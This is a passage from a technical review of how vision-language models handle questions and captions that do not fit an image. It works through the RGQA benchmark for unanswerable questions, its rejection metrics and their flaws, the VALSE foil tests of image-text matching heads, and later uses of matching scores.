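The RGQA ("realistic GQA") test set contains 26,591 answerable questions from a test portion of GQA, a dataset of questions composed by software. Zhang and colleagues added 29,046 questions that cannot be answered from the accompanying photograph. They made these by pairing GQA questions with different photographs or editing the questions slightly. Answerable and unanswerable questions start with much the same words, so the form of a question does little to help a model tell them apart, and the model has to compare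 the question with the photograph.

### Four kinds of unanswerable question

Half of the method relies on CLIP. For each photograph, Zhang and colleagues used CLIP's similarity score to rank the GQA questions that belong to other photographs. The 50 lowest-ranked questions became candidates for the CLIP-Easy subset, in which the question and picture have almost nothing in common. For CLIP-Hard, they sampled 85 questions from the 2,500 highest-ranked. These mostly mention the kinds of things that the photograph shows. In one example, the photograph shows shoes and somebody wearing something, and the question is unanswerable only because it combines the two wrongly.

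The other half consists of edited versions of questions that belong to the photograph. A program finds the nouns and adjectives in each question. For PT-Easy (PT stands for "perturbation"), it replaces each object with a different one chosen at random. For PT-Hard, it keeps the objects but changes their attributes to others that GQA's annotations record for the same kind of object. It also swaps spatial words for their opposites, such as "left" for "right". Another rule removes questions that contain their own answer, like "What color are the black shoes?".

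| Subset | Where the question comes from | Example | Unanswerable | Answerable | Overlap in CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Easy | Another photograph, low similarity | How is the vehicle to the left of the ambulance called? | 5,689 | 5,469 | 0.01 |
| CLIP-Hard | Another photograph, high similarity | What are the jars sitting on top of? | 11,264 | 9,061 | 0.86 |
| PT-Easy | The same photograph, objects replaced | Does the hair that is not long look small? | 6,130 | 6,111 | 0.51 |
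| PT-Hard | The same photograph, attributes or relations changed | On which side is the wood mirror? | 5,963 | 5,950 | 0.91 |

A model fine-tuned in the usual way answered these four examples with "train", "desk", "yes" and "right". It gave these answers even when its rejection threshold was strict enough to lower its accuracy on answerable questions to 55%.

Neither procedure guarantees that a question is unanswerable, since a question from another photograph may happen to fit. Eight annotators with experience in vision-language research therefore judged every candidate as valid or invalid. Zhang and colleagues showed them a control question alongside each candidate to check their attention. "Is there a tv stand?" is valid for any photograph, because "no" is an answer, while "What color is the hills above the cat?" is invalid if there is no hill above the cat. The annotators were told to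 mark doubtful cases as valid, for instance when the image was unclear or the wording confusing. RGQA leaves those cases out, so the remaining candidates should be questions that an attentive person would refuse to answer.

The last column of the table shows how much CLIP's scores for the answerable and unanswerable pairs overlap in each subset. At an overlap of 0, a cut-off on the CLIP score would separate the two groups perfectly, and at 1 the score would be useless. The overlap for CLIP-Easy is tiny mostly because its questions were selected for their low CLIP scores. PT-Hard was not selected this way, and its overlap of 0.91 is the same as Zhang and colleagues measured for VizWiz, the dataset of questions from visually impaired people. By this measure, the hard subsets are about as subtle as questions from real users. CLIP has weaknesses, such as mixing up the attributes of several objects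 in one picture, that could skew the subsets that depend on it. The edited questions were included partly to guard against this.

### Scoring answers and refusals together

The fixed answer lists of these models have no option to abstain, so the test needs a rule for turning their outputs into refusals. Zhang and colleagues use the simplest rule in their main comparison. The confidence for an image-question pair $x$ is the highest probability that the answer head assigns to any answer, $c(x) = \max_k p_k$. The model accepts the question and gives its top answer if $c(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$, and rejects it otherwise.

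Let $A$ be the set of answerable questions and $U$ the set of unanswerable ones. Two rates describe the model at a given threshold:

$$\mathrm{ACC}(\theta) = \frac{|\{x\in A : c(x)>\theta \text{ and the answer is right}\}|}{|A|}, \qquad \mathrm{FPR}(\theta) = \frac{|\{x\in U : c(x)>\theta\}|}{|U|}.$$

ACC is the share of answerable questions that the model both accepts and answers correctly. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of unanswerable questions that it accepts. A lower threshold raises both.

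Suppose a model has confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on four answerable questions and gets only the third wrong. On four unanswerable questions, its confidences are 0.85, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Threshold | Right answers accepted | ACC | Unanswerable questions accepted | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0.9 | 1/4 | none | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.9, 0.8 | 2/4 | 0.85 | 1/4 |
| 0.35 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 | 3/4 | 0.85, 0.5 | 2/4 |
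| 0 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 | 3/4 | all four | 1 |

Three figures summarise the trade-off:

- Full accuracy (FACC) is the highest value that ACC reaches, which is the model's ordinary accuracy when it never refuses. Here it is 3/4.
- FF95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where ACC is 95% of FACC. In the example, 95% of 0.75 is 0.7125, and only accepting all three right answers gets that far. The threshold has to drop below 0.4, so FF95 is 2/4. Lower is better, and a model whose confidence had nothing to do with answerability would score about 95%.
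- AUAF is the area under the curve of ACC against FPR. Higher is better.

The area is easy to compute by hand. As the threshold falls, FPR rises by $1/|U|$ each time it passes the confidence of an unanswerable question $u$, and the height of the curve at that point is $\mathrm{ACC}(c(u))$. So

$$\mathrm{AUAF} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\mathrm{ACC}(c(u)) = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac14+\frac24+\frac34+\frac34\right) = 0.5625.$$

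In this form, AUAF splits into two factors. $\mathrm{ACC}(c(u))$ counts the right answers that have a higher confidence than $u$, so, leaving ties aside,

$$\mathrm{AUAF} = \mathrm{FACC}\times S,$$

where $S$ is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unanswerable question. In the example, nine of the twelve possible pairs are in the correct order, so $S = 0.75$, and $0.75 \times 0.75 = 0.5625$. A model with uninformative confidence would have an $S$ of 0.5, and one that separated its right answers from the unanswerable questions perfectly would have an $S$ of 1. AUAF can therefore go up because the model answers more questions correctly, without any change in how well it rejects.

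### The nine models and their scores

Seven of the nine models are new to this report or appear under a new name. BUTD is the attention network that the MUTANT experiments call UpDn. It uses a pretrained object detector but has no vision-language pretraining, so it is the natural baseline. ViLT is a joint transformer that works on image patches instead of detected objects. Oscar adds the detector's object labels to the input as extra words, and its matching task replaces these labels with labels from another image while keeping the caption unchanged. VinVL is a successor of Oscar with a stronger detector, and its matching task replaces either the text or the labels. MDETR learns to find the objects that a text mentions. BLIP combines ITM with a contrastive loss and caption generation. SwapMix is a method that swaps the features of irrelevant objects for others to make an existing network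 depend less on those objects.

The table gives averages over the four subsets, in percent. The AUAF averages are the published ones, and those in the other two columns were calculated from the published figures for each subset.

| Model | Objectives in vision-language pretraining | FACC | FF95 | AUAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD (2018) | None | 52.7 | 73.3 | 36.50 |
| UNITER (2019) | ITM, MLM, MRM, word-region alignment | 56.5 | 74.7 | 39.01 |
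| LXMERT (2019) | ITM, MLM, MRM, question answering | 60.0 | 75.5 | 42.60 |
| Oscar (2020) | Matching by swapped labels, masked words and labels | 61.9 | 74.9 | 43.20 |
| VinVL (2021) | Matching by swapped text or labels, masked words and labels | 64.1 | 79.1 | 44.89 |
| ViLT (2021) | ITM, MLM | 58.6 | 72.9 | 43.21 |
| MDETR (2021) | Locating the objects in a text, no ITM | 62.0 | 75.9 | 44.46 |
| SwapMix (2022) | Depends on the underlying network, which the comparison does not name | 59.8 | 73.8 | 43.18 |
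| BLIP (2022) | ITM, contrastive, caption generation | 51.3 | 76.9 | 35.23 |

Eight of the models were fine-tuned on GQA. Zhang and colleagues lacked the computing power to do this for BLIP, so they used a version fine-tuned on other question-answering data and had it rank GQA's candidate answers. BLIP's last place is therefore weak evidence about its pretraining. Zhang and colleagues also typed questions about absent objects into BLIP's public demo, where it answered as if the objects were there.

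Two entries in the published results look wrong. LXMERT's full accuracy on CLIP-Easy is listed as 0.87 in both the preprint and the conference version, but as 60.87 in the supplement, which is the figure used here. VinVL's results on PT-Easy (AUAF 41.68, FF95 84.27, FACC 63.38) are almost identical to its results on PT-Hard (41.67, 84.26 and 63.37), although the two subsets contain different questions. All eight other models score at least 4.2 points higher in AUAF on PT-Easy than on PT-Hard. If VinVL did too, its average would be about 46 or more, and the statement by Zhang and colleagues that all nine models average below 45 would be slightly wrong.

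At the threshold that keeps 95% of its right answers, a typical model in this table accepts about three quarters of the unanswerable questions. Larger and newer models did little better than small ones. Vardi, Nir and Shamir (2025) report in *CLIP-UP* that recent models built around a language model have improved but still tend to answer unanswerable questions. They suspect this is partly because nearly all the questions in the training data are valid, as was the case in VQA fine-tuning.

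### More right answers, little better rejection

BUTD has the lowest AUAF of the eight models that had trained on GQA, and VinVL has the highest. This could suggest that pretraining taught the models to recognise unanswerable questions. Dividing AUAF by FACC gives $S$, which removes the effect of accuracy:

| Model | CLIP-Easy | CLIP-Hard | PT-Easy | PT-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
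| UNITER | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| LXMERT | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Oscar | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| VinVL | 0.77 | 0.72 | doubtful | 0.66 |
| ViLT | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| MDETR | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| SwapMix | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| BLIP | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

On PT-Hard, all nine models fall between 0.64 and 0.66. Pretraining on millions of image-text pairs made no visible difference to whether a wrong attribute or a reversed relation lowered a model's confidence. VinVL's AUAF on this subset is 8 points higher than BUTD's, almost entirely because VinVL is more accurate. A model with VinVL's accuracy and BUTD's separation would have an AUAF of 41.5, compared with VinVL's actual 41.67.

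Pretraining may help more on the subsets with cruder mismatches. ViLT reaches 0.78 on CLIP-Easy and 0.79 on PT-Easy, compared with 0.72 and 0.71 for BUTD. But UNITER and Oscar score at most 0.02 higher than BUTD on any subset, and UNITER scores slightly lower than BUTD on two.

From BUTD to LXMERT, accuracy on the answerable questions in CLIP-Hard rises from 53.1 to 60.5, and AUAF rises from about 36 to about 42. Most of the AUAF increase comes from the higher accuracy, because AUAF depends on accuracy as well as on how well a model separates answerable from unanswerable questions. BUTD's separation combined with LXMERT's accuracy would give an AUAF of 41.2, so about five of the six and a half points require no improvement in detection. The increase is therefore weaker evidence than Zhang and colleagues suggest for their conclusion that better reasoning helps a model detect unanswerable questions.

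Pretraining looks even worse on FF95. On CLIP-Easy, BUTD has the lowest false acceptance rate of the nine models, 64.75%, while the others range from 69.39% for BLIP to 76.25% for LXMERT. This does not make BUTD the best at rejecting unanswerable questions, because FF95 also depends on which questions a model answers correctly. The threshold must be low enough to keep 95% of the model's right answers, including many in which it has little confidence. BUTD gets fewer questions right, and these are probably the easier ones, on which its confidence is high. A more accurate model also has to keep low-confidence right answers to harder questions, which lowers the threshold and lets in more unanswerable questions. ViLT, for example, has a better $S$ than BUTD on CLIP-Easy but a worse FF95 (69.62%). The only conclusion both measures support is that pretraining improved accuracy much more than rejection.

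Comparing the models' pretraining objectives doesn't suggest that ITM produced the small gains either. MDETR was pretrained without a matching task, but its separation is close to that of VinVL and ViLT and better than UNITER's on every subset. This is weak evidence, because the models also differ in their image features, pretraining data and fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues trained BUTD on GQA for one pass through the data and UNITER and LXMERT for seven. For four of the models, they downloaded versions fine-tuned by others.

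### Other ways of measuring confidence

The highest answer probability may be a poor sign of a mismatch between question and image, since a question can make one answer likely whatever the image shows. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a household robot that is asked which side of the food to cut when it sees only a cat. It answers "top", probably because the training data contain many cakes. In a sample of 500 questions, the standard models had high confidence on both answerable and unanswerable questions.

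LXMERT's AUAF was also nearly the same on CLIP-Easy (42.39) as on CLIP-Hard (42.60). CLIP-Easy questions have almost nothing to do with the image, so they should have been far easier to reject if LXMERT's confidence tracked how well a question fits the image.

Research on classifiers offers other scores for detecting inputs unlike the training data. They are known as post-hoc scores because they work on a finished model without further training. Zhang and colleagues tried several on BUTD, UNITER and LXMERT:

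- ODIN divides the model's raw outputs by a large constant and slightly alters the image features before measuring the highest probability.
- The energy score combines the raw outputs for several answers. The version used here takes the top two.
- The Mahalanobis score ignores the answer probabilities and uses the network's internal features. It measures how far the feature vector $h(x)$ of a new question lies from the nearest group of training questions with the same answer:

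$$d(x) = \min_k\,(h(x)-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_k).$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the average feature vector for answer $k$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ adjusts for how much the features normally vary in each direction. A large distance counts as low confidence.

The tests also included a rule that detects mismatches without the question-answering model. It runs an object detector on the photograph and rejects a question if any noun in it is missing from the list of detected objects.

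| Score | BUTD, average AUAF | UNITER, average AUAF | LXMERT, average AUAF | LXMERT, FF95 on CLIP-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest answer probability | 36.50 | 39.01 | 42.60 | 76.25 |
| ODIN | 36.50 | 39.02 | 42.61 | 76.43 |
| Energy | 36.52 | 39.03 | 41.44 | 76.88 |
| Mahalanobis | 26.26 | 34.70 | 47.83 | 9.79 |
| Object detector rule | 30.67 | 32.84 | 35.09 | 93.21 |

ODIN and the energy score give almost the same results as the highest probability, which is computed from the same raw outputs. ODIN divides these outputs by a constant and slightly changes the image features. When each answer has its own sigmoid, the division cannot change how questions rank by top probability, so only the change to the image features could make a difference. The object detector rule does worse than the highest probability for all three models, probably because it rejects too many good questions. For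 example, a person may ask about a "vehicle" where the detector has found a "car".

Zhang and colleagues conclude that post-hoc scores do not help, but the Mahalanobis score on LXMERT is a large exception. It cuts the false acceptance rate from 76% to 10% on CLIP-Easy, from 79% to 61% on CLIP-Hard, from 62% to 44% on PT-Easy and from 85% to 75% on PT-Hard. So after fine-tuning, LXMERT's internal features still contained clear information about whether a question belonged to a photograph, even though its answer probabilities hardly reflected it.

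LXMERT also had the matching task closest to this test, because the task included mismatched questions. Tan and Bansal took 1.07 million of its pretraining sentences from GQA. If the mismatched sentences came evenly from all the data, LXMERT was trained over 20 passes on around ten million pairs of a photograph and an unrelated GQA question, each labelled "mismatched". The CLIP-Easy subset consists of such pairs. LXMERT's pretraining had therefore covered the distinction this subset tests, so the model did not have to transfer a skill from captions to questions or detect a single wrong word. It still had the highest false acceptance rate of the nine models when the answer head's confidence determined which questions to reject.

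One possible explanation is that LXMERT learned to recognise unrelated questions from ITM and kept this ability through fine-tuning, but its answer head did not use it. The results for the other two models are consistent with this. BUTD was never trained on matching, and its Mahalanobis score separates correctly answered questions from unanswerable ones hardly better than chance on three of the four subsets. UNITER was trained on matching with captions and other descriptions instead of questions, and the score made its average AUAF worse. The pattern across the subsets also fits. LXMERT benefits most where the question is entirely unrelated to the image and least where one attribute or relation is wrong. Training on random mismatches rarely requires a model to detect such small errors.

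Three models are too few to establish this, especially as LXMERT differs from the other two in more than its matching task. It was also pretrained on question answering, which might have given its features a structure that suits the Mahalanobis score. Two experiments could have settled much of the matter. Zhang and colleagues could have pretrained the same model with and without ITM and compared how well each version rejected questions, or they could have given the image and question to the matching head, which had already learned to label image-text pairs as matched or mismatched. They pretrained no models themselves, however, and none of their rejection methods used a matching head from pretraining. Their surprise that ITM had not helped is therefore justified for the models' answers, but the results do not show that ITM taught the models nothing about mismatched questions.

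### People on the same questions

To compare the models with people, Zhang and colleagues asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to accept or reject 50 answerable and 50 unanswerable questions from each subset. They then set each model's threshold so that it accepted the same share of answerable questions as the workers did, and compared how many unanswerable questions each rejected. Matching the acceptance rates prevents a model from scoring well by rejecting everything.

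The workers rejected fewer of the unanswerable questions in CLIP-Hard and PT-Hard than in the easy subsets, so people also find the subtle mismatches harder to spot. The best system, an ensemble of models trained on deliberately mismatched questions, did better than the ordinary fine-tuned models. It came close to the workers on the easy subsets but fell far short of them on the hard ones.

Each subset has only 50 unanswerable questions, so a human rejection rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Small differences between people and models on the easy subsets therefore mean little. The workers' mistakes also suggest that some of the hard questions are debatable, even though the expert annotators had already discarded those they found ambiguous. The workers also had an advantage unrelated to perception, because they knew to look for invalid questions, while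 the ordinary fine-tuned models had learned only to choose an answer.

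## Wrong details in captions: the matching head tested directly on VALSE

Fine-tuning for question answering discards the matching head, so the models' answers on RGQA cannot show what that head had learned. Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues (2021) tested the head directly in *VALSE*. They paired each photograph with a correct caption and with a foil, a copy of the caption with one word or phrase changed to make it false. They then compared each model's matching scores for the two, without further training. This tests one of the conditions ITM must meet to help with false premises, that the model can detect a single wrong detail in a text that otherwise fits the image.

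### Six kinds of wrong detail

VALSE contains 6,795 photographs with a caption and a foil, divided among six linguistic phenomena.

| Phenomenon | Caption | Change in the foil | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | There are no animals shown. | "no animals" becomes "animals" | 505 |
| Plurality | A small copper vase with some flowers in it. | "some flowers" becomes "exactly one flower" | 851 |
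| Counting | There are four zebras. | "four" becomes "six" | 2,459 |
| Spatial relations | A cat plays with a pocket knife on a table. | "on" becomes "underneath" | 535 |
| Actions | A man shouts at a woman. | The man and the woman swap roles, or another verb replaces "shouts" | 1,633 |
| Coreference | Buffalos walk along grass. Are they in a zoo? No. | "No" becomes "Yes" | 812 |

Parcalabescu and colleagues also included 943 examples from *FOIL it!*, an older dataset in which the foil names a related object instead of the one in the photograph.

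A foil is useful only if it is false. "A mother talks to her son" would be a poor foil for "A mother scolds her son", because it is still true. For plurality and spatial relations, VALSE checked foils with a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and removed those that did not contradict the caption. Three crowd workers then looked at every photograph with both texts, without knowing which was the caption. An example stayed in the benchmark if at least two workers judged the caption accurate and the foil inaccurate, and 87.7% of the candidates passed.

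A foil should also not be recognizable from its wording alone. "A man stands under a chair" sounds wrong whatever the photograph shows. Parcalabescu and colleagues therefore used language models to suggest plausible prepositions and verbs, and kept word frequencies similar in captions and foils. As a check, they gave the texts without the photographs to GPT-1 and GPT-2, two early language models, and counted how often each assigned the caption a higher probability than the foil. If the wording contained no clues, each model would favor the caption about half the time.

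### Ranking two captions and judging one

Let $s(v_n, c_n)$ be the matching score of photograph $v_n$ with its caption $c_n$, and $s(v_n, f_n)$ its score with the foil $f_n$. Pairwise accuracy is the share of the $N$ photographs for which the caption scores at least as high as its own foil:

$$\mathrm{PAIR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[s(v_n,c_n)\ge s(v_n,f_n)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, compares every caption with every foil, including those for other photographs. Leaving ties aside,

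$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[s(v_n,c_n) > s(v_m,f_m)\big].$$

The strictest measure is accuracy on yes-or-no decisions, where the model accepts a text if its score is above 0.5. Chance is 50% on all three. Suppose a matching head gives these scores:

| Photograph | Caption | Foil |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.55 |

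Each caption scores higher than its own foil, so pairwise accuracy is 100%. The caption scores higher in six of the nine possible combinations of a caption and a foil, which gives an AUROC of 67%. But all three captions and all three foils score above 0.5, so the head classifies every foil as a match and its accuracy is 50%.

Pairwise ranking gives higher accuracy than a fixed threshold because the caption and foil share a photograph and nearly all their words. Anything that shifts both matching scores equally, such as a blurred object or an unusual scene, doesn't affect their ranking. A fixed threshold has to work for all photographs, and the differences between photographs can easily hide the small drop in score caused by one wrong word.

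ViLBERT shows the same effect on replaced verbs. Its pairwise accuracy is 70.7%, its AUROC 57.2% and its yes-or-no accuracy 52.6%. It accepted 93.2% of the correct captions but rejected only 11.9% of the foils. Its score usually fell when the verb was wrong, but rarely far enough to change its answer from yes to no.

When someone asks about a horse that is not in the picture, the model has no correct version of the question to compare it with. It has to decide whether to refuse based on that one text, so AUROC and yes-or-no accuracy are better measures than pairwise accuracy of whether a matching score could trigger abstention.

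### What the heads detected

The table gives AUROC in percent for three models. ViLBERT 12-in-1 is ViLBERT with further supervised training on twelve tasks, including question answering, image retrieval and locating the objects that a phrase mentions.

| Wrong detail | LXMERT | ViLBERT | ViLBERT 12-in-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object name (*FOIL it!*) | 76.9 | 75.2 | 81.0 |
| Existence | 60.5 | 52.5 | 96.3 |
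| Plurality | 57.3 | 54.1 | 67.4 |
| Counting, balanced numbers | 53.8 | 50.8 | 72.0 |
| Counting, numbers up to three | 57.7 | 51.6 | 77.8 |
| Counting, large numbers made small | 50.5 | 53.5 | 75.1 |
| Spatial relation | 51.9 | 51.2 | 55.8 |
| Verb replaced | 52.1 | 57.2 | 61.3 |
| Participants swapped | 47.6 | 57.8 | 55.0 |
| Coreference, main set | 49.8 | 49.9 | 59.8 |
| Coreference, small clean set | 49.5 | 49.9 | 59.6 |
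| Average | 55.2 | 54.9 | 69.2 |

LXMERT and ViLBERT score only slightly above chance on average, and much of that margin comes from *FOIL it!*. Without it, both average about 53. LXMERT's low average is unlikely to be due to unfamiliar pictures, because most of VALSE's photographs come from COCO, which was also in LXMERT's pretraining data.

Both heads detect wrong object names fairly well but score low on existence, where the foils add or remove the word "no" while naming the same object. A head that recognises animals but ignores "no" would give "There are animals shown" and "There are no animals shown" the same score. LXMERT's answers to questions with "not" had already suggested that it often overlooks negation.

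The 12-in-1 model scores 96.3 on existence, compared with 52.5 for ViLBERT with pretraining alone, so the ViLBERT architecture can handle this combination of object and negation. The existence and counting captions were adapted from "how many" questions in a question-answering dataset, so the supervised tasks had probably given the 12-in-1 model practice with similar material. Its scores show what labelled data can add to ViLBERT and do not measure ITM.

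Even this model is only slightly better than chance on spatial relations (55.8) and swapped participants (55.0). In a yes-or-no decision, it accepted 93.5% of the correct captions about spatial relations but rejected only 13.3% of the foils. The swaps are not hard for people, since all three crowd workers chose the caption in 80% of the swap examples that stayed in the benchmark, about the same as for existence (81%). The figure for spatial relations was only 60%, so some of those foils may be debatable and a perfect score is probably unachievable.

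Parcalabescu and colleagues also tested VisualBERT, which rejected nearly everything, including 99.7% of the correct captions. They suspect its unusual form of ITM is the cause. In pretraining, VisualBERT receives a photograph with a correct caption and is trained to predict whether a second sentence also fits. The mismatched sentences used in pretraining usually differ from the correct caption in many ways, whereas a foil differs by a word or two.

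This pattern agrees with the RGQA results, where most models were better at distinguishing answerable questions from questions about replaced objects than from questions with a wrong attribute or relation.

### What the text-only scores imply

Without seeing any photographs, GPT-1 chose the correct caption in 77.2% of the spatial-relation examples and GPT-2 in 75.0%. The precautions against implausible foils therefore worked only partly, and a vision-language model that scored 75% on these examples might not be using the photographs.

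None of the matching heads in *VALSE* reached that level. Bugliarello, Sartran and colleagues (2023) ran the same test on newer models in *Measuring Progress in Fine-grained Vision-and-Language Understanding*. ALBEF and X-VLM were pretrained with ITM, MLM and a contrastive loss, and X-VLM also learned to locate objects and match phrases to parts of the image. ClipCap, which feeds CLIP's image features to GPT-2, has no matching head, so Bugliarello and colleagues ranked the two texts by the probability ClipCap assigned to each. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent.

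| Model | Spatial relation | Participants swapped | Object name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, text only | 75.0 | 76.9 | 80.7 |
| LXMERT | 60.2 | 45.8 | 87.1 |
| ViLBERT | 57.2 | 68.3 | 86.9 |
| ViLBERT 12-in-1 | 67.7 | 58.9 | 86.9 |
| ALBEF, 14 million images | 70.7 | 60.5 | 96.1 |
| BLIP, 129 million images | 66.2 | 59.0 | 93.2 |
| BLIP-2 | 65.6 | 63.2 | 96.0 |
| X-VLM, 16 million images | 73.1 | 64.6 | 91.9 |
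| ClipCap, trained on COCO | 89.7 | 86.5 | 97.1 |

The newer matching heads nearly solve the ranking task for object names, but on relations and swapped participants they still do worse than a text-only language model. ITM does little to teach a model which texts are plausible, because the mismatched texts are real captions of other photographs and sound as natural as the matched ones. ClipCap does learn plausibility because it is trained to predict text, and its high scores on relations and swaps may come more from GPT-2's knowledge of language than from the image.

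More pretraining data improved accuracy only slightly. When ALBEF's pretraining set grew from 4 to 14 million images, its average pairwise accuracy on VALSE rose from 69.1 to 69.4. BLIP's rose from 67.8 to 68.8 when its set grew from 14 to 129 million.

Bugliarello and colleagues also tested yes-or-no decisions on VSR, a dataset of true and false statements about spatial relations, with the threshold at 0.5. Chance is 50%, and BLIP scored 46.9%, ALBEF 58.3%, BLIP-2 61.5% and X-VLM 64.3%. By 2023, matching heads could rank a correct object name above a wrong one very reliably, but they were still poor at classifying a single statement about a spatial relation as true or false.

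### Why random negatives teach so little about details

The ITM loss, binary cross-entropy on the matching score, suggests an explanation. Consider a model that recognises the main objects in a photograph and ignores how they are arranged:

| Text for a photograph of a cat on a table | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| True caption: "A cat on a table" | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Random negative: "Two planes on a runway" | 0.02 | 0.02 |
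| One wrong preposition: "A cat underneath a table" | 0.94 | 2.81 |

The model's loss on the third text would be about 55 times its loss on the first, but random sampling almost never pairs the third text with this photograph. On the pairs that training does draw, the model already gets an average loss below 0.04 by checking for a cat and a table.

We can estimate how much the model would gain by learning the difference. Suppose that training includes $q$ nearly correct captions for every true one, and that the model cannot tell them apart. The best it can do is to give both the same score, $s = 1/(1+q)$. The loss per true caption is then

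$$-\ln\frac{1}{1+q} - q\ln\frac{q}{1+q} = (1+q)\ln(1+q) - q\ln q.$$

This is also the most that learning the detail could reduce the loss. The reduction is about 0.001 if there is one nearly correct caption for every 10,000 true ones, and 1.39 if every true caption comes with a foil. The one-in-10,000 frequency is only an illustration, but it shows why a detail that so rarely decides the label has almost no influence on training. At that frequency, the best shared score is 0.9999, so a model that gives both captions the same score minimizes its loss by confidently accepting the nearly correct one.

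*Negative Sample is Negative in Its Own Way* (2021) illustrates the gap between recognizing a caption for a different scene and recognizing one with a few wrong words. Ordinary training for image retrieval uses negative sentences that describe scenes very different from the photograph, so they are easy to tell apart from the correct ones. CLIP's contrastive loss also relies mainly on captions from other images as negatives. When the researchers generated sentences with only a few wrong words, CLIP scored them about as high as the true captions, or higher.

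Bugliarello and colleagues also tested ALBEF and X-VLM every 10,000 steps during pretraining. Accuracy at retrieving COCO images by caption, which mostly requires telling different scenes apart, rose steadily. Accuracy on VALSE's counting tests peaked early and then declined, and accuracy on its coreference tests fluctuated. Longer training therefore made the models better at telling scenes apart, but not at every detail.

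The training data may also be partly responsible. Dönmez, Tilli and colleagues (2026), in *HNC*, attribute the weakness to the loose connection between images and texts collected from the web. If a true caption barely describes its photograph, checking each word does little to help a model match the two. They also found that training on hard negatives improved mismatch detection, which suggests that the choice of negatives also matters. *VALSE* cannot separate the two causes, because it compares finished models that differ in both data and design.

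### From captions to questions

A matching head trained on captions is not trained to identify what a question assumes. It might give "What colour is the horse on the sofa?" a low score because the image contains no horse, or merely because questions are an unfamiliar form of text.

VALSE's coreference examples resemble visual question answering, since each contains a caption, a question and an answer. LXMERT scores 49.8 on them, although about a third of its pretraining sentences were questions. But the question fits the photograph in both the correct and the altered version, and only the answer differs. These examples therefore test whether the head can verify an answer, not whether it can recognise an unanswerable question.

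Turning a question into a statement gives it the form of a caption. *Seeing past words* (2020) supplied the templates that *VALSE* uses for counting, which turn "How many elephants can you see?" and its answer into a statement such as "You see four elephants." *Declaration-based Prompt Tuning for Visual Question Answering* (2022) trained a language model to rewrite a wider range of questions, although "why" and "how" questions proved difficult to convert, and then used ITM to choose among candidate answers. *Language Guided Visual Question Answering* (2023) joined the question to each answer option without rewriting it and picked the combination with the highest matching score. The last two methods rank answers, so they select one even if the question has a false premise.

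Researchers now also give unaltered questions to matching heads to find the useful parts of a video. *Wavelet-based Frame Selection by Detecting Semantic Boundary for Long Video Understanding* (2026) scores each frame against the question with BLIP-2's head, and *FORTE* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does the same with BLIP. In *FORTE*'s tests on four video benchmarks, a current vision-language model answered 60.3% of the questions correctly with 64 evenly spaced frames and 64.6% with the 64 highest-scoring frames. The scores evidently carry some information about which images suit a question. ITM may not be essential to this, because CLIP's similarity score gave almost the same accuracy, 64.4%. A ranking also always puts some frame first, even if the object in the question never appears in the video.

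Kitamura and Kanezaki (2026), in *Informative Viewpoint Selection for Episodic-Memory Embodied Question Answering using Omnidirectional Images*, use BLIP-2's matching head to select views from a robot's recordings. They consider the pretrained head "suboptimal" for this because it was trained on captions, so they fine-tune it on about 441,000 image-question pairs, after removing questions like "What is in the picture?" that fit almost any image. If no view scores above a threshold, they treat the scores as unreliable and sample views evenly. This fallback does not account for the possibility that the question is unanswerable.

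*Map-based Modular Approach for Zero-shot Embodied Question Answering* (2024) comes closer to a decision about a single image. Its system turns the question into a statement and uses BLIP-2 or CLIP to score how well the statement matches what a robot currently sees. If the score exceeds a threshold, the robot stops and answers. Otherwise, it keeps moving. The robot could in principle use this rule to reject a question after a fruitless search, but the rule is designed to find an object that the question assumes is there.

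Other work on detecting irrelevant questions does not use a pretrained matching head. *Question Relevance in VQA* (2016), which predates ITM pretraining, compared a question with captions and questions that other models had generated for the image. *QIRL* (2025) applies a threshold to an image-question matching score, but trains the matcher on relevant and irrelevant questions. No published test appears to measure how well a pretrained matching head, without further training, separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

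The nearest substitute is a test by Kim, Song and Lim (2026) in *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*. They kept InstructBLIP frozen and looked for signals that distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions in UNK-VQA, a dataset made by altering the images or questions of VQA 2.0. They tested on 1,000 questions of each kind. The cosine similarity between CLIP's image and question vectors gave an AUROC of 54.3%, and InstructBLIP's confidence in its answer gave 53.9%, a difference well within the margin of error. A simple classifier trained on the features of the Q-Former, the module that learned ITM in BLIP-2's pretraining, reached 52.1%.

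These figures are discouraging, but a matching score could not be expected to detect every unanswerable question in UNK-VQA. Only 22.6% of the unanswerable questions in the sample are unanswerable because the image lacks the necessary objects or information. The others have several plausible answers, are hard to understand or need outside knowledge, and such questions can still fit the image. On the questions with missing information alone, CLIP's similarity reached 54.9% and the Q-Former classifier 53.9%, so the mix of reasons does not explain most of the poor results. The Q-Former was also trained further without ITM after BLIP-2's first stage, and Kim and colleagues did not use its original matching head.

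## Removing and changing the objectives: what matching and masking each contribute

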